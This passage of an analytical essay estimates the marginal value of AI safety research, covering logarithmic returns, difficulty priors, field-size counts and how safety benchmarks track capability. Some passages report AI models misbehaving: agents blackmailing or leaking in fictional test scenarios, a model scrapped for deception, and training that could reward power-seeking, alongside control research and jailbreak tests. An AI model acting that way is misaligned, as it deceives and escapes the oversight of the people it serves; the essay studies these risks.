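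A young field may also be unable to use more money. One person who assessed adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors found no organisations working on it, so there was nowhere to give. In other cases the first sums are too small to achieve much. When COVID appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because making and distributing a vaccine to billions of people costs far more.

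The lack of a shared framework is a further obstacle. The historian Thomas Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for the concepts and methods that a scientific community takes for granted, and described research before a paradigm as little more than collecting facts at random. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* applies this to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers. In the post's hypothetical example, researchers study a quantity that rises when a system gets warmer, and also when two separate gases mix. A physicist would recognise it as entropy, but researchers without that concept might conclude that they had found a component with two unrelated functions, and more measurements of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

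In a preparadigmatic field, most researcher-years may achieve little, while the few that supply the missing concept make all later work more productive. Suppose a paradigm would triple the output of a field of 1,000 people. Finding it a year sooner is then worth 2,000 extra researcher-years. This value depends on how many people will use the paradigm, whereas on a logarithmic curve early work is valuable because few people have worked on the problem so far. The logarithmic curve also implies that any competent newcomer's work is more valuable when the field is small, but in a preparadigmatic field nearly all of a newcomer's value comes from the small chance that they find the concept.

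People who rank causes have disagreed about which description fits AI safety. In a forum discussion of Eli Lifland's 2022 post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a commenter named Ben, who had written about the subject in an 80,000 Hours newsletter, guessed that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk would be very cost-effective, and that returns would probably be 10 to 100 times lower once tens or hundreds of billions had been spent. Lifland found this plausible but not obvious. He said AI safety seemed preparadigmatic, so it did not necessarily have "low-hanging fruit", and that it was unclear whether past work, apart from building up the field, had done more good than harm.

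Ben agreed but still guessed that returns were logarithmic "the whole way down", with perhaps slightly increasing returns for the first $100 million or 100 people. Another commenter, who had worked on the cost-effectiveness comparison with resilient foods, also thought logarithmic returns were reasonable. He or she noted, however, that those analyses had applied them only to about the first $3 billion for AI safety. None of the three offered data on AI safety.

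Ben's exception looks irrelevant if it applies to the whole field, which passed 100 people long ago, but it matters much more if it applies to each problem separately. A thousand researchers spread over the 105 areas in O'Brien and colleagues' survey would average fewer than ten per area, so almost every area could still have increasing returns. Neither Ben nor the 80,000 Hours career guide, which makes a similar exception, explains whether the 100-person limit applies to a field or to a single problem.

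### Whether AI safety is still preparadigmatic

A preparadigmatic field lacks agreed problems, methods or standards for what counts as a solution. Of these, AI safety researchers come closest to agreeing on the problems. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short definition by a group that studies the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, says alignment has an agreed cluster of problems but no agreed concepts, theories or methods. Even the agreement on problems is open to dispute, since *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) finds no shared meaning for "value alignment". It also objects to treating alignment as a mainly technical problem, because safety depends on how people and institutions use a system.

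Some researchers now describe AI safety methods as if the field were ordinary engineering. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), by an alignment researcher, reports that models have become better aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. It argues that alignment needs repeated experiments and ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to instructions, and it rejects the view that only one clever idea is missing. Such work resembles the steady accumulation of improvements in semiconductors, so this account supports the transfer argument more than most descriptions of the field do.

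*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* measures the difficulty of alignment in person-years and places it between the steam engine and the Apollo programme. Its rough guess is that the work is 10–20% done. If that means 10–20% of the total effort, a logarithmic curve would cover only two or three more doublings before the work was finished. An estimate like this makes sense only if people already know roughly what work is left.

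Interpretability researchers disagree about whether their field has a paradigm. Lee Sharkey (2025) argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that it does, and that the field has gone through two "waves" of research and recently entered a crisis that may lead to a third. The researcher Adam Shai agreed with much of this but regretted that the paradigm comes from computational neuroscience, which has struggled to explain brains. Another commenter replied that the field still had no satisfactory paradigm for the questions that matter most. Sharkey's waves resemble Holton's branches, each of which starts well and then slows down. If Sharkey is right, returns to interpretability depend on whether the next wave arrives, which can't be predicted by counting researcher-years.

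Standards are the least settled of the three. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and engineers have written them for dangerous technologies for decades. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI developers' safety cases for departing from those established methods. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that the normal standards of AI research are inadequate for alignment and proposes eight principles to replace them. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* opposes a plan to judge progress in interpretability by practical results, because work that passes such a test may not produce understanding.

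Some AI safety work is past the preparadigmatic stage despite these disagreements. Developers have routine methods for training models to follow instructions and for measuring how often they fail, and a new researcher can start improving those methods at once. A newcomer who wants to prove that a very capable system will remain safe has no comparable starting point. If few people work on that problem, the logarithmic formula assigns a high value to adding another researcher for that reason alone, even though there may be so few because nobody has found a way to begin.

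## From steady progress to the chance of solving one problem

The records of chips, crops and drugs track quantities that keep growing, such as transistors per chip or yield per acre, and no level of these counts as solving a problem. To estimate a safety researcher's value, we need the probability that people solve a particular problem before a deadline, such as making very capable AI systems reliably safe before a company builds one. We can't get that probability from steady growth in some measure of progress unless we also know how much progress is enough.

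Scores on AI alignment audits, for example, can show that models are improving without showing how much further they have to go. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the company's automated audits in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). One AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving, and a third judges the result. The Claude models of September and November 2025 each did better than their predecessors. Yet Leike also writes that nobody has solved the problem of aligning systems whose work people can no longer understand.

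### The chance of success in the next doubling

Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem gets a chance of success from beliefs about difficulty. Suppose the problem takes D researcher-years to solve, and that D is log-uniform between a minimum x and a maximum M, so it is equally likely to fall in any doubling within that range. The chance that z researcher-years are enough is then

ln(z/x) / ln(M/x)

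Now suppose people have spent E researcher-years without solving the problem, and would have recognised a solution if they had found one. Every difficulty below E is ruled out, and D is now log-uniform between E and M. The chance that the next doubling of effort solves the problem is

P(D ≤ 2E, given D > E) = ln(2) / ln(M/E)

The minimum has dropped out. The answer is simply one divided by the number of doublings left before effort reaches M.

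| Maximum difficulty, relative to effort so far (M/E) | Doublings left | Chance that the next doubling solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 30% |
| 100 | 6.6 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 5% |

The logarithm in this derivation comes from the prior, which spreads probability evenly over doublings, and not from the history of any field. The formula would be the same if chips had stopped improving in 1975, so data on semiconductors are not evidence for or against it.

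Growth data could help if researchers had a measure of progress and could say roughly what level of it would count as a solution. Suppose progress rises with effort to the power p, as in the calculations for chips and corn, and solving the problem requires improving the measure by an unknown factor, distributed log-uniformly between 1 and F. The chance that the next doubling of effort solves the problem is then p ln(2)/ln(F). If F is 1,000, this is about 51% with the power for chips (5.1) and 3.3% with the power for corn when the count includes crop protection (0.33). We can estimate p from historical data, but F is a judgment about the specific problem, and people don't even agree on what to measure for AI safety.

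The deadline matters because it limits how much work people can do. In finm's model of all-or-nothing problems, others will do a certain amount of work anyway, and your addition matters only if it makes the difference between failure and success. If a stock of 5,000 researcher-years grows by 25% a year, it will reach about 46,600 by a deadline in ten years, or 9.3 times today's level. If the maximum difficulty is 1,000 times today's stock, the chance that someone solves the problem in time is ln(9.3)/ln(1,000), or 32%. One extra researcher-year raises that chance by about 1 in 320,000. Dividing by today's stock instead of the stock at the deadline would give 1 in 35,000.

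finm also warns against using a single best guess of the difficulty. In the same example, someone whose best guess is 50,000 researcher-years might think that an extra push of 3,400 would turn certain failure into certain success. With difficulty spread over the whole range, the push raises the chance of success by only about one percentage point. The wider the range on a logarithmic scale, the less any given amount of extra work achieves.

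If the published guesses came from this prior, a 5% chance per doubling would mean that the problem could take up to a million times the effort so far. The 2026 career calculator assumes a stock of 15,000 researcher-years, so its maximum would be 15 billion researcher-years, or more than two years of work by every adult alive. The 3% that Denkenberger and colleagues use would put the maximum at about ten billion times the effort so far.

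Few people can have such limits in mind. A low figure more plausibly reflects doubt that the problem has a solution, or that developers would use one. In a reply to readers of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt suggests accounting for the first doubt by multiplying the answer by the probability that the problem is solvable. If that probability is 50%, and there are ten doublings left if the problem is solvable, the next doubling has a 5% chance of success.

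Failure should then lower our confidence that a solution exists. After five unsuccessful doublings, the probability that the problem is solvable falls from 50% to 33%, and the chance that the sixth doubling solves it is 6.7%. Someone who had been sure from the start that a solution existed would put that chance at 20%.

### Two readings of "5% per doubling"

A 5% reduction per doubling could mean 5% of the remaining risk or 5 percentage points. The table starts from a 50% risk. After ten doublings, a proportional reduction would leave about 60% of the original risk (0.95¹⁰), or a risk of about 30%, while a percentage-point reduction would remove all 50 points and leave no risk.

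| Doublings | Risk left, 5% proportional cut each time | Risk left, 5 percentage points each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 45% |
| 5 | 39% | 25% |
| 10 | 30% | 0% |
| 11 | 28% | −5%, which is impossible |

The lower the starting risk, the sooner the percentage-point version reaches zero and has to stop. From 20%, it lasts four doublings, and from the calculator's 0.75%, it doesn't last even one. The log-uniform prior has a built-in stopping point, because the problem is certain to be solved once effort reaches M. The proportional version can continue indefinitely, but it assumes that enough research could remove nearly all the risk, whereas under Jones's saturating curve some risk remains however much research is done.

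Confusing a percentage-point cut in risk with a proportional cut can considerably change the estimated value of the next researcher. At a 50% risk, a five-point cut is twice as large as a 5% proportional cut, and at a 10% risk it is ten times as large. With Denkenberger and colleagues' inputs, the 3% proportional cut equals 0.16 percentage points. Mistaking it for three percentage points would overstate the value of a career about 18-fold.

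Each reading also corresponds to a different belief about difficulty. Under the log-uniform prior, each doubling adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of success, as judged before work begins. As doublings fail, the chance that the next one succeeds rises from one in ten to one in nine, then one in eight, because fewer possibilities remain. The proportional reading matches the Pareto distribution, which has no maximum difficulty. After z researcher-years without success, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives the chance that the next researcher-year succeeds as α/z, where a larger α means an easier problem. The chance for a whole doubling is 1 − 2^(−α), or 5% when α is 0.074, however many doublings have failed.

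Cotton-Barratt finds the log-uniform version easier to use because people can estimate the greatest plausible difficulty more readily than α. In the table, the risk after ten doublings is either 30% or zero, depending on which version is used.

### How much can tractability vary?

In the formula, raising the maximum difficulty from ten times the effort so far to a million times lowers the chance of solving the problem with each doubling of effort only sixfold. Thomas Kwa used a different argument in 2022 to argue that most problems people seriously consider fall within a 100-fold range of tractability. He was responding to people who accept that one cause is 300 times larger than another but would still give the smaller one a third as many resources, because the larger might be 100 times less tractable.

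Kwa's baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by the next doubling of resources. One doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times as tractable, but important problems that easy are rare. A problem a tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for a 10% chance. Kwa thinks most problems solvable in theory are easier than that. Kwa suggests that 1,000 times the resources could give humanity a much better than 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famously hard conjecture about prime numbers. So tractability usually lies between 1% and 100% per doubling.

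Under a log-uniform prior, even Kwa's lower end is hard to reach. A 1% chance per doubling implies that 100 doublings remain, so the maximum difficulty is about 10³⁰ times the effort so far.

Kwa allows three exceptions:

- Returns may depart strongly from a logarithm. Clearing a heap of rubbish from a yard has roughly linear returns, because you can keep paying people to take more away.
- The problem may have no solution, even in theory.
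- There may be no plan of attack, as with the antigravity research that Hamming and his colleagues never tried.

The last exception could apply to alignment. One commenter pointed out that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, say they see no promising way to approach the core of the problem.

Another reader asked whether Kwa was assuming the conclusion. Kwa replied that the assumption is that a single problem's tractability stays about the same as resources grow, while the conclusion is about differences between problems. This answers the charge of circularity, but the assumption still needs support, which Kwa draws mainly from Cotton-Barratt's model.

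The discussion was less conclusive about a harder case, in which a high-school student has spent 100 hours on a problem of unknown difficulty without solving it. Kwa thought the chance of success in the next 100 hours was probably above 1%, since the student might find a trick. A commenter thought a lower figure was reasonable if the student had tried every available method and couldn't learn new ones. Kwa wavered, then concluded that the chance depends on whether new material is available, and suggested that an academic subfield working on alignment seems less likely to get stuck than a lone student. The commenter also estimated that 20 researchers working half-time for five years had put 100,000 hours into technical alignment without agreeing on a solution, and took this as evidence that the problem is unusually hard.

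Part of the narrow range may come from how people define problems. Nobody describes world hunger as over 90% solved, although more than 90% of people have enough to eat. If we always define a problem as the part that remains and looks manageable, tractability will seem similar across causes whatever the underlying returns are. Kwa's range also holds only if more work helps. One grantmaker has suggested that most proposals for governing AI are about as likely to do harm as good. The expected effect of such an intervention can be close to zero, far outside the range.

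Cotton-Barratt liked Kwa's argument but added that the logarithmic model is "essentially an ignorance prior", so anyone who understands a problem's structure can depart from it. For the COVID vaccine, he argued, going from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have given an appreciable chance of success. Early spending can also be valuable because it attracts later spending, which might make returns roughly logarithmic in expectation. But with COVID, far more than $2 million was obviously coming anyway.

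He also noted that some problems have logarithmic returns ex post, because many small contributions solve them, but called this a significantly smaller class. The transfer argument therefore supports much less, because the records of older fields are evidence only about returns ex post. Researchers should also expect a logarithmic model to fit less well as they learn more about alignment.

### Thresholds and problems that must all be solved

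The COVID example describes a problem with a known minimum difficulty. Suppose safety research achieves nothing until it reaches 40,000 researcher-years, and its difficulty is log-uniform from there up to 5 million. If the field has accumulated 5,000 researcher-years, the next three doublings have no chance of success, and the fourth has a chance of ln(2)/ln(125), or 14%.

Today's work still counts towards the total at the deadline. If the field will reach 80,000 researcher-years in time, one more researcher-year adds about 1 in 390,000 to the chance of success, whether someone does it this year or later, but if the field will reach only 20,000, it adds nothing. The value of an extra year therefore depends on whether the field will pass the threshold in time, and little on the current total. A funder who can attract many others may therefore achieve something where a single researcher can't.

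Solving alignment may also require solving several problems. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, describes four steps for keeping an advanced AI from going rogue even when it has a real opportunity to succeed. The first step, getting it to follow instructions when it has no such opportunity, isn't enough by itself. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* likewise defines a solution as meeting several conditions, including the ability to get a significant part of the benefits of superintelligence from superintelligent AI agents.

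Suppose success requires solving four separate problems, each with a difficulty that is log-uniform over ten doublings, and effort is divided equally among them. After k doublings, each problem has a k/10 chance of being solved. If the difficulties are independent, the chance that all four are solved is (k/10)⁴. The table shows how many percentage points each doubling adds to the chance of overall success, both in this case and when solving any one of the four is enough.

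| Doubling | A single problem | All four needed | Any one of four enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0.01 | 34 |
| Second | 10 | 0.15 | 25 |
| Fifth | 10 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| Tenth | 10 | 34 | 0.01 |

When all four solutions are needed, the marginal value of a researcher-year rises until the effort stock has grown 20-fold. On a logarithmic curve, it would have fallen to a twentieth of its starting value by then. Small fields would therefore be poor places to add one researcher but good places to add thousands. Assuming that the four problems are independent probably exaggerates this pattern, since a technique that solves one alignment problem may well help with the others.

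The chance of success also depends on how researchers divide their effort among problems, which a single figure for accumulated effort doesn't show. *A central AI alignment problem* argues that some technical obstacles are much more central than others, such as working out how to aim a capable AI at any goal at all, and that almost nobody is working on the most central ones. Suppose success requires solving four problems and everyone works on the same three. The field could then double repeatedly without improving its chance of success. An additional researcher would contribute almost nothing by joining the work on those three, but perhaps a great deal by working on the fourth.

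### How hard people think alignment is

A log-uniform prior spreads its probability evenly over orders of magnitude of difficulty, but someone might think alignment is probably either easy or close to impossible. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides a range from "very easy to impossible" into three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing training methods are already largely sufficient. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is possible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

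Anthropic expects safety research to have the most impact in the intermediate scenarios, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose there is a 40% chance that alignment is easy enough to be solved anyway, a 40% chance that it is impossible, and a 20% chance that the difficulty is log-uniform over the next ten doublings. Extra research can change the outcome only in the last case, so the next doubling has a 2% chance of making the difference, compared with 10% under the plain log-uniform prior.

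Multiplying average importance by average tractability can overstate the value of work when the most important problems are also the hardest to solve. finm imagines a coin flip that decides which of two puzzles you get. One pays $1,000 but has at most a 0.1% chance of being solved in an hour, and the other pays $1 and is almost certain to be solved. Multiplying the average reward by the average chance of success gives about $250, but the expected value of an hour's work is about $1. Alignment could be similar if research makes fast progress where there is little danger and almost none where the danger is greatest.

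The phrase "given failure so far" also assumes that people would have recognised success. But Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If we can't tell whether existing methods are sufficient, we can't rule out difficulties below E. Suppose the prior runs from a thousandth of today's effort to a thousand times it. There is then an even chance that we already have a solution, so the chance that the solution lies in the next doubling of effort is 5%, half what it would be if we knew that everything so far had failed.

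More recent statements still cover most of the range. In November 2025, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. It uses a difficulty scale from Chris Olah, also a researcher at Anthropic, that runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. Hubinger thinks most current models are fairly well aligned, but he sees little evidence to rule out alignment being as hard as Apollo. So far, people can read what a model did and judge whether it misbehaved, and the misaligned models they have found were easy to catch.

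Leike is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike accepts that aligning a superintelligence could be extremely difficult, but argues that people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. That would make the threshold for human researchers much lower. Leike notes that this still depends on whether human-level researchers can find the answer.

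Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (September 2026) reported a blunter statement from Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), which is close to the pessimistic end, predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Later in 2026, after OpenAI scrapped a planned model because tests had found it deceptive, the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested that alignment might be impossible, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

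None of these statements is an estimate of D, and some are as much about what companies will do as about how hard the research is. People who had to get it right first time could fail to solve even a problem on the scale of the steam engine. Inventors needed 71 years to get from the first commercial steam pump to a steam-powered vehicle, and that vehicle had no brakes. The statements show that well-informed people, including colleagues at one company, put substantial weight on very different difficulties. This supports using a wide prior, but not necessarily a flat one.

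### Many small contributions

The all-or-nothing model may be too harsh, because an unsolved problem doesn't always cause a catastrophe. Hubinger describes three ways in which training could produce a dangerously misaligned model, and in early 2024 gave each a probability of being catastrophic:

- 5–10% for misalignment from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text (he has since lowered this to 1–5%)
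- 10–15% for later training that accidentally selects a misaligned persona
- 20–25% for training on long tasks in the real world, which may reward a model for seeking power

The midpoints of the ranges, with the lower figure for pre-training, give a total risk of about 34% if the threats are independent. Removing the persona threat alone would lower it to about 25%, as would halving the threat from long tasks. Survival still requires avoiding all three threats, but none is certain to be fatal, so either change would be a large benefit even if the other two threats stayed the same.

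Much current safety work is of this kind. Leike reports that fairly simple additions to the training data reduced agentic misalignment, one kind of misbehaviour in Claude models, to almost nothing in tests. Hubinger treats control research as a second layer of defence that gains time if alignment is incomplete.

If many separate contributions each reduce the risk, Cotton-Barratt's many-problem argument becomes relevant again, and so do the histories of fields that advanced by accumulating improvements. But the contributions must not share a weakness. Ten safeguards that each independently halve the risk would together reduce it about 1,000-fold. If all ten depend on people understanding what a model is doing, they could all fail once models become too capable for people to understand.

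## What counts as AI safety effort when mainstream machine learning contributes

Many of the people whose work makes AI safer have never worked for an AI safety organisation. Engineers train models to follow instructions because customers want that, and academics study how neural networks compute their answers because they find it interesting. If such work helps, it belongs in the effort stock. Write E for the work of dedicated safety researchers and W for relevant work done outside the field, both in researcher-years. The logarithmic curve then becomes

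benefit = a + b ln(E + W)

and one more researcher-year is worth

b/(E + W)

If returns are b times the natural log of total effort, one more researcher-year adds about b divided by the researcher-years already done. The 2026 career calculator sets safety effort, E, at 15,000, so the gain is b/15,000 if no outside work counts. Counting 150,000 researcher-years from mainstream machine learning lowers it to b/165,000, an eleventh as much.

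The drop is elevenfold only if b stays the same, which depends on what people mean when they guess the effect of a doubling. Suppose someone thinks that doubling safety effort would lower the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points. If they mean all relevant work, the elevenfold drop follows. If they mean only the dedicated field, the three points come from adding 15,000 researcher-years to a total of 165,000, an increase of just 9%. The next researcher-year is then worth only 28% less than it would be without outside work. But this reading also implies that doubling the total would remove 24 percentage points of risk, which is impossible if the risk is lower than that. Denkenberger and colleagues leave room for both readings, because they ask about doubling all the work that people would do on AI safety but divide the answer by the size of the safety research community.

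Outside work also makes returns diminish more slowly. If the dedicated field grows from 15,000 to 150,000 researcher-years, the value of the next researcher-year falls tenfold when there is no useful outside work, but only by a factor of 1.8 when there are 150,000 researcher-years of it. Returns to a field that is small relative to useful outside work are therefore close to linear, and its small size is a poor reason to join it.

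### How large the field is

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a forum post from September 2025, estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. It lists 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations and estimates how many staff at each work on safety. The same author's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. An exponential curve with growth of 21% a year fits the technical staff numbers since 2010.

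A field that had always grown at that rate would have accumulated about 5.8 times its current annual effort. That comes to about 3,500 researcher-years for the technical staff, or 6,300 for everyone. The whole field would reach the calculator's figure of 15,000 around 2030.

Commenters pointed out that the post actually counts people at AI safety organisations. It leaves out academics who work on safety without using the label and may include staff who mostly do other things. The post lists 25 people at one Cambridge centre, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant topics. The technical list also includes one organisation twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other.

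The figures for AI companies are especially uncertain. The post gives a total of 85 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including 15 at OpenAI. Six months later, Olson (2026) counted about 373 safety staff at those three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

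OpenAI's safety staff can hardly have grown thirteenfold in six months, so the two counts must use different definitions of safety work. Mentat notes that alignment research, policy and the moderation of everyday misuse are different jobs, and that it is unclear which of them the column includes. Replacing the post's figures for company staff, including governance staff, with 373 would raise the total for the field from 1,100 to about 1,400. With 21% growth, the number of technical staff, as defined in the post, would have risen from 600 to about 730 by September 2026.

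Machine learning as a whole is far larger than AI safety, though estimates of the ratio vary. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports a Georgetown University analysis of AI papers from 2017 to 2022. In 2026, a separate project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, and found that 2,328, or about 4%, were on safety.

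| Measure | Safety share | Other work for each unit of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2017–2022 | under 2% | at least 49 |
| Staff at four AI companies, 2026 | 3.4% | 28 |
| Papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | 4.2% | 23 |
| Papers at the same conferences, 2026 only | 8.3% | 11 |

The project could retrieve the full text of about 2,300 safety papers in the conference data, and only about 600 of them had a link to an AI safety organisation, training programme or funder on its list. The linked share fell from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026, so most of the recent growth has come from people outside the dedicated field.

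If papers are a fair measure of effort, counting the unlinked safety papers as outside work cuts the value of one more researcher to about a quarter. To cut it to an eleventh, we would also have to count about 8% of the 53,000 papers on other topics. These ratios probably overstate the role of outsiders, because dedicated researchers publish much of their work outside conferences, as blog posts, reports and preprints.

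The amount of outside work also differs greatly between topics. The project found 657 conference papers on interpretability but only nine on control and five on "model organisms" (models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them). Compared with applying the formula to each topic separately, using a single W for the whole field would undervalue a new researcher in control and overvalue one in interpretability.

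### Work with more than one purpose

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest case of work that serves both safety and business. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers use the method to make a model follow instructions and decline dangerous requests, and it also makes a chatbot more helpful and so easier to sell. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes, without endorsing, an argument that the method is "business alignment", because so many of the preferences concern tasks such as writing code and summarising documents.

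The knowledge belongs in the effort stock whoever paid for it. But an extra safety researcher who works on such a method may add less than b/(E + W), because a company with a commercial reason to improve the method would probably have hired someone anyway. The researcher then contributes the time saved and any safety features the company would have left out.

People work on interpretability for a wider mix of reasons. A researcher may want to detect deception, find out why a product fails or understand neural networks for their own sake, and the same technique may serve all three aims. The word "robustness", by contrast, covers rather different problems. A carmaker wants a vision system to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume, while a safety researcher may want a chatbot to keep refusing when someone tries to trick it into explaining how to make a weapon. Progress on the first problem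 need not help with the second.

Job titles also aren't enough to decide what counts as safety work. At the leading AI companies, some safety staff explore new methods and others build them into products. The second group has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Counting only the first group leaves out people without whom the research wouldn't affect the models the public uses.

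### How far general progress raises safety scores

Ren and colleagues tested how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. They gave 26 chat models 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to combine the results into one capability score per model, which captured about 71% of the variation in the test results. For each safety benchmark, they ranked the models by capability score and by safety score, treating a higher safety score as safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

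| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Robustness to misleading text | ANLI | 82% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to bypass safeguards | Three types of attack | −28% to −43% |
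| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −81% to −88% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and several of the safety benchmarks correlated with capability at least that strongly. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the benchmarks mainly tracked capability or computing power. They warned of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a more capable model as a safer one.

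For the problems in the upper rows, mainstream research raises the scores whether or not anyone works on safety, so W is large. In the last two rows, scores got worse as models became more capable, so mainstream progress adds to the problem. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that larger models will not solve by themselves. The formula leads to a similar conclusion, since b/(E + W) is highest where W is small.

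However, the correlations cannot be used to estimate W. They compare how the models rank, not how much they improved, so a correlation of 80% does not mean that mainstream work produced 80% of the progress. The companies with the most capable models may also employ the most safety researchers, in which case some of the progress is due to E. A benchmark score can also track capability even if the danger it is meant to measure does not track capability. For example, a model may do better on TruthfulQA because it knows more facts, which is little evidence of whether it would lie when lying helped it.

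The choice of metric can matter as much as the topic. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Across language models, calibration had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy when measured by the Brier score, but 20.1% when measured by a metric that removes the part of the Brier score that rewards accuracy.

Later studies support the general finding but make it harder to summarise. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of the benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to one another, though the relationship with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The results held for models released before and after October 2024. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests or wrongly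 refuses harmless ones were exceptions.

Desai and colleagues also found that a test's format was a better predictor than its stated topic of which other tests it resembled. Some of the correlations in *Safetywashing* may therefore arise because safety and capability tests both look like school exams. This similarity can't be the whole explanation, because MT-Bench consists of open-ended conversations graded by another AI model, and its scores still had a 79% correlation with capability.

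For AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, the relationship is less stable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of +0.60 between models' general knowledge and their success at customer-service tasks. Knowledge had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios among 21 models, but only −0.16 among 40. Two safety benchmarks seemed to trade off strongly among seven models, but the pattern disappeared among 18. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 models is small by this standard, so their moderate correlations deserve less trust than their very high ones.

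*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that on several benchmarks, more capable agents misbehave more or are easier to attack. It treats this finding as preliminary because the evidence comes from the benchmarks' own developers. If the pattern holds, mainstream progress creates more work for people who study agents.

Safety is also more than one quantity, so outside work cannot simply raise or lower it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three separate factors were needed to describe the results. One factor explained 47% of the variation, and all three together explained 77%. The main factor was strictness, which ran from tests that reward refusing harmful requests to a test that penalises refusing harmless ones. A developer who makes a model stricter can raise its scores on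 some safety tests and lower its score on another without making any overall progress.

### When safety work speeds up AI

Safety work also spills over into capabilities. Besides making AI easier to sell, it can speed up development through people and ideas. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* says that alignment ideas and the communities around them played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the world might be better without all three, though its author is quite uncertain about this.

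It is tempting to treat harmful work as negative effort and subtract it from E, but this gives a strange result. Subtracting 5,000 researcher-years from 15,000 would raise the value of the next one by half, as if speeding up AI had made some safety research undone and easy to do again. A separate cost is clearer. If each researcher-year of safety work also raises the risk by c, its net value is

b/(E + W) − c

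The first term shrinks as the stock grows, but c need not. Suppose that doubling all relevant work lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. One more researcher-year then lowers that chance by 96 in 100 million if the stock is 15,000 researcher-years, but by only 9 in 100 million if it is 165,000. If the extra work also speeds up AI enough to raise the chance by 20 in 100 million, it is clearly worth doing in the first case and harmful in the second. The amount of outside work counted can therefore change the estimated effect of an extra researcher from beneficial to harmful.

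The cost c also varies by topic. Improvements in training from human feedback go straight into products. A test that shows whether a model has dangerous knowledge is less likely to make the next model more capable, though its results may reassure customers.

### How the resilient-foods comparison handled the same problem

Denkenberger and colleagues faced a similar choice when estimating past spending on resilient foods. They counted only direct work on preparing for a catastrophe. In a footnote, they acknowledge that companies have developed mushrooms and gas-digesting bacteria for other reasons, and that this work could easily have saved tens of millions of dollars in preparation costs.

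They count this money as relevant to the whole $100 million programme but not to the next dollar. Their reason is that commercial research on bacteria doesn't help with some cheap and valuable steps that come first, such as planning how to tell national leaders about the foods through mass and social media after a catastrophe.

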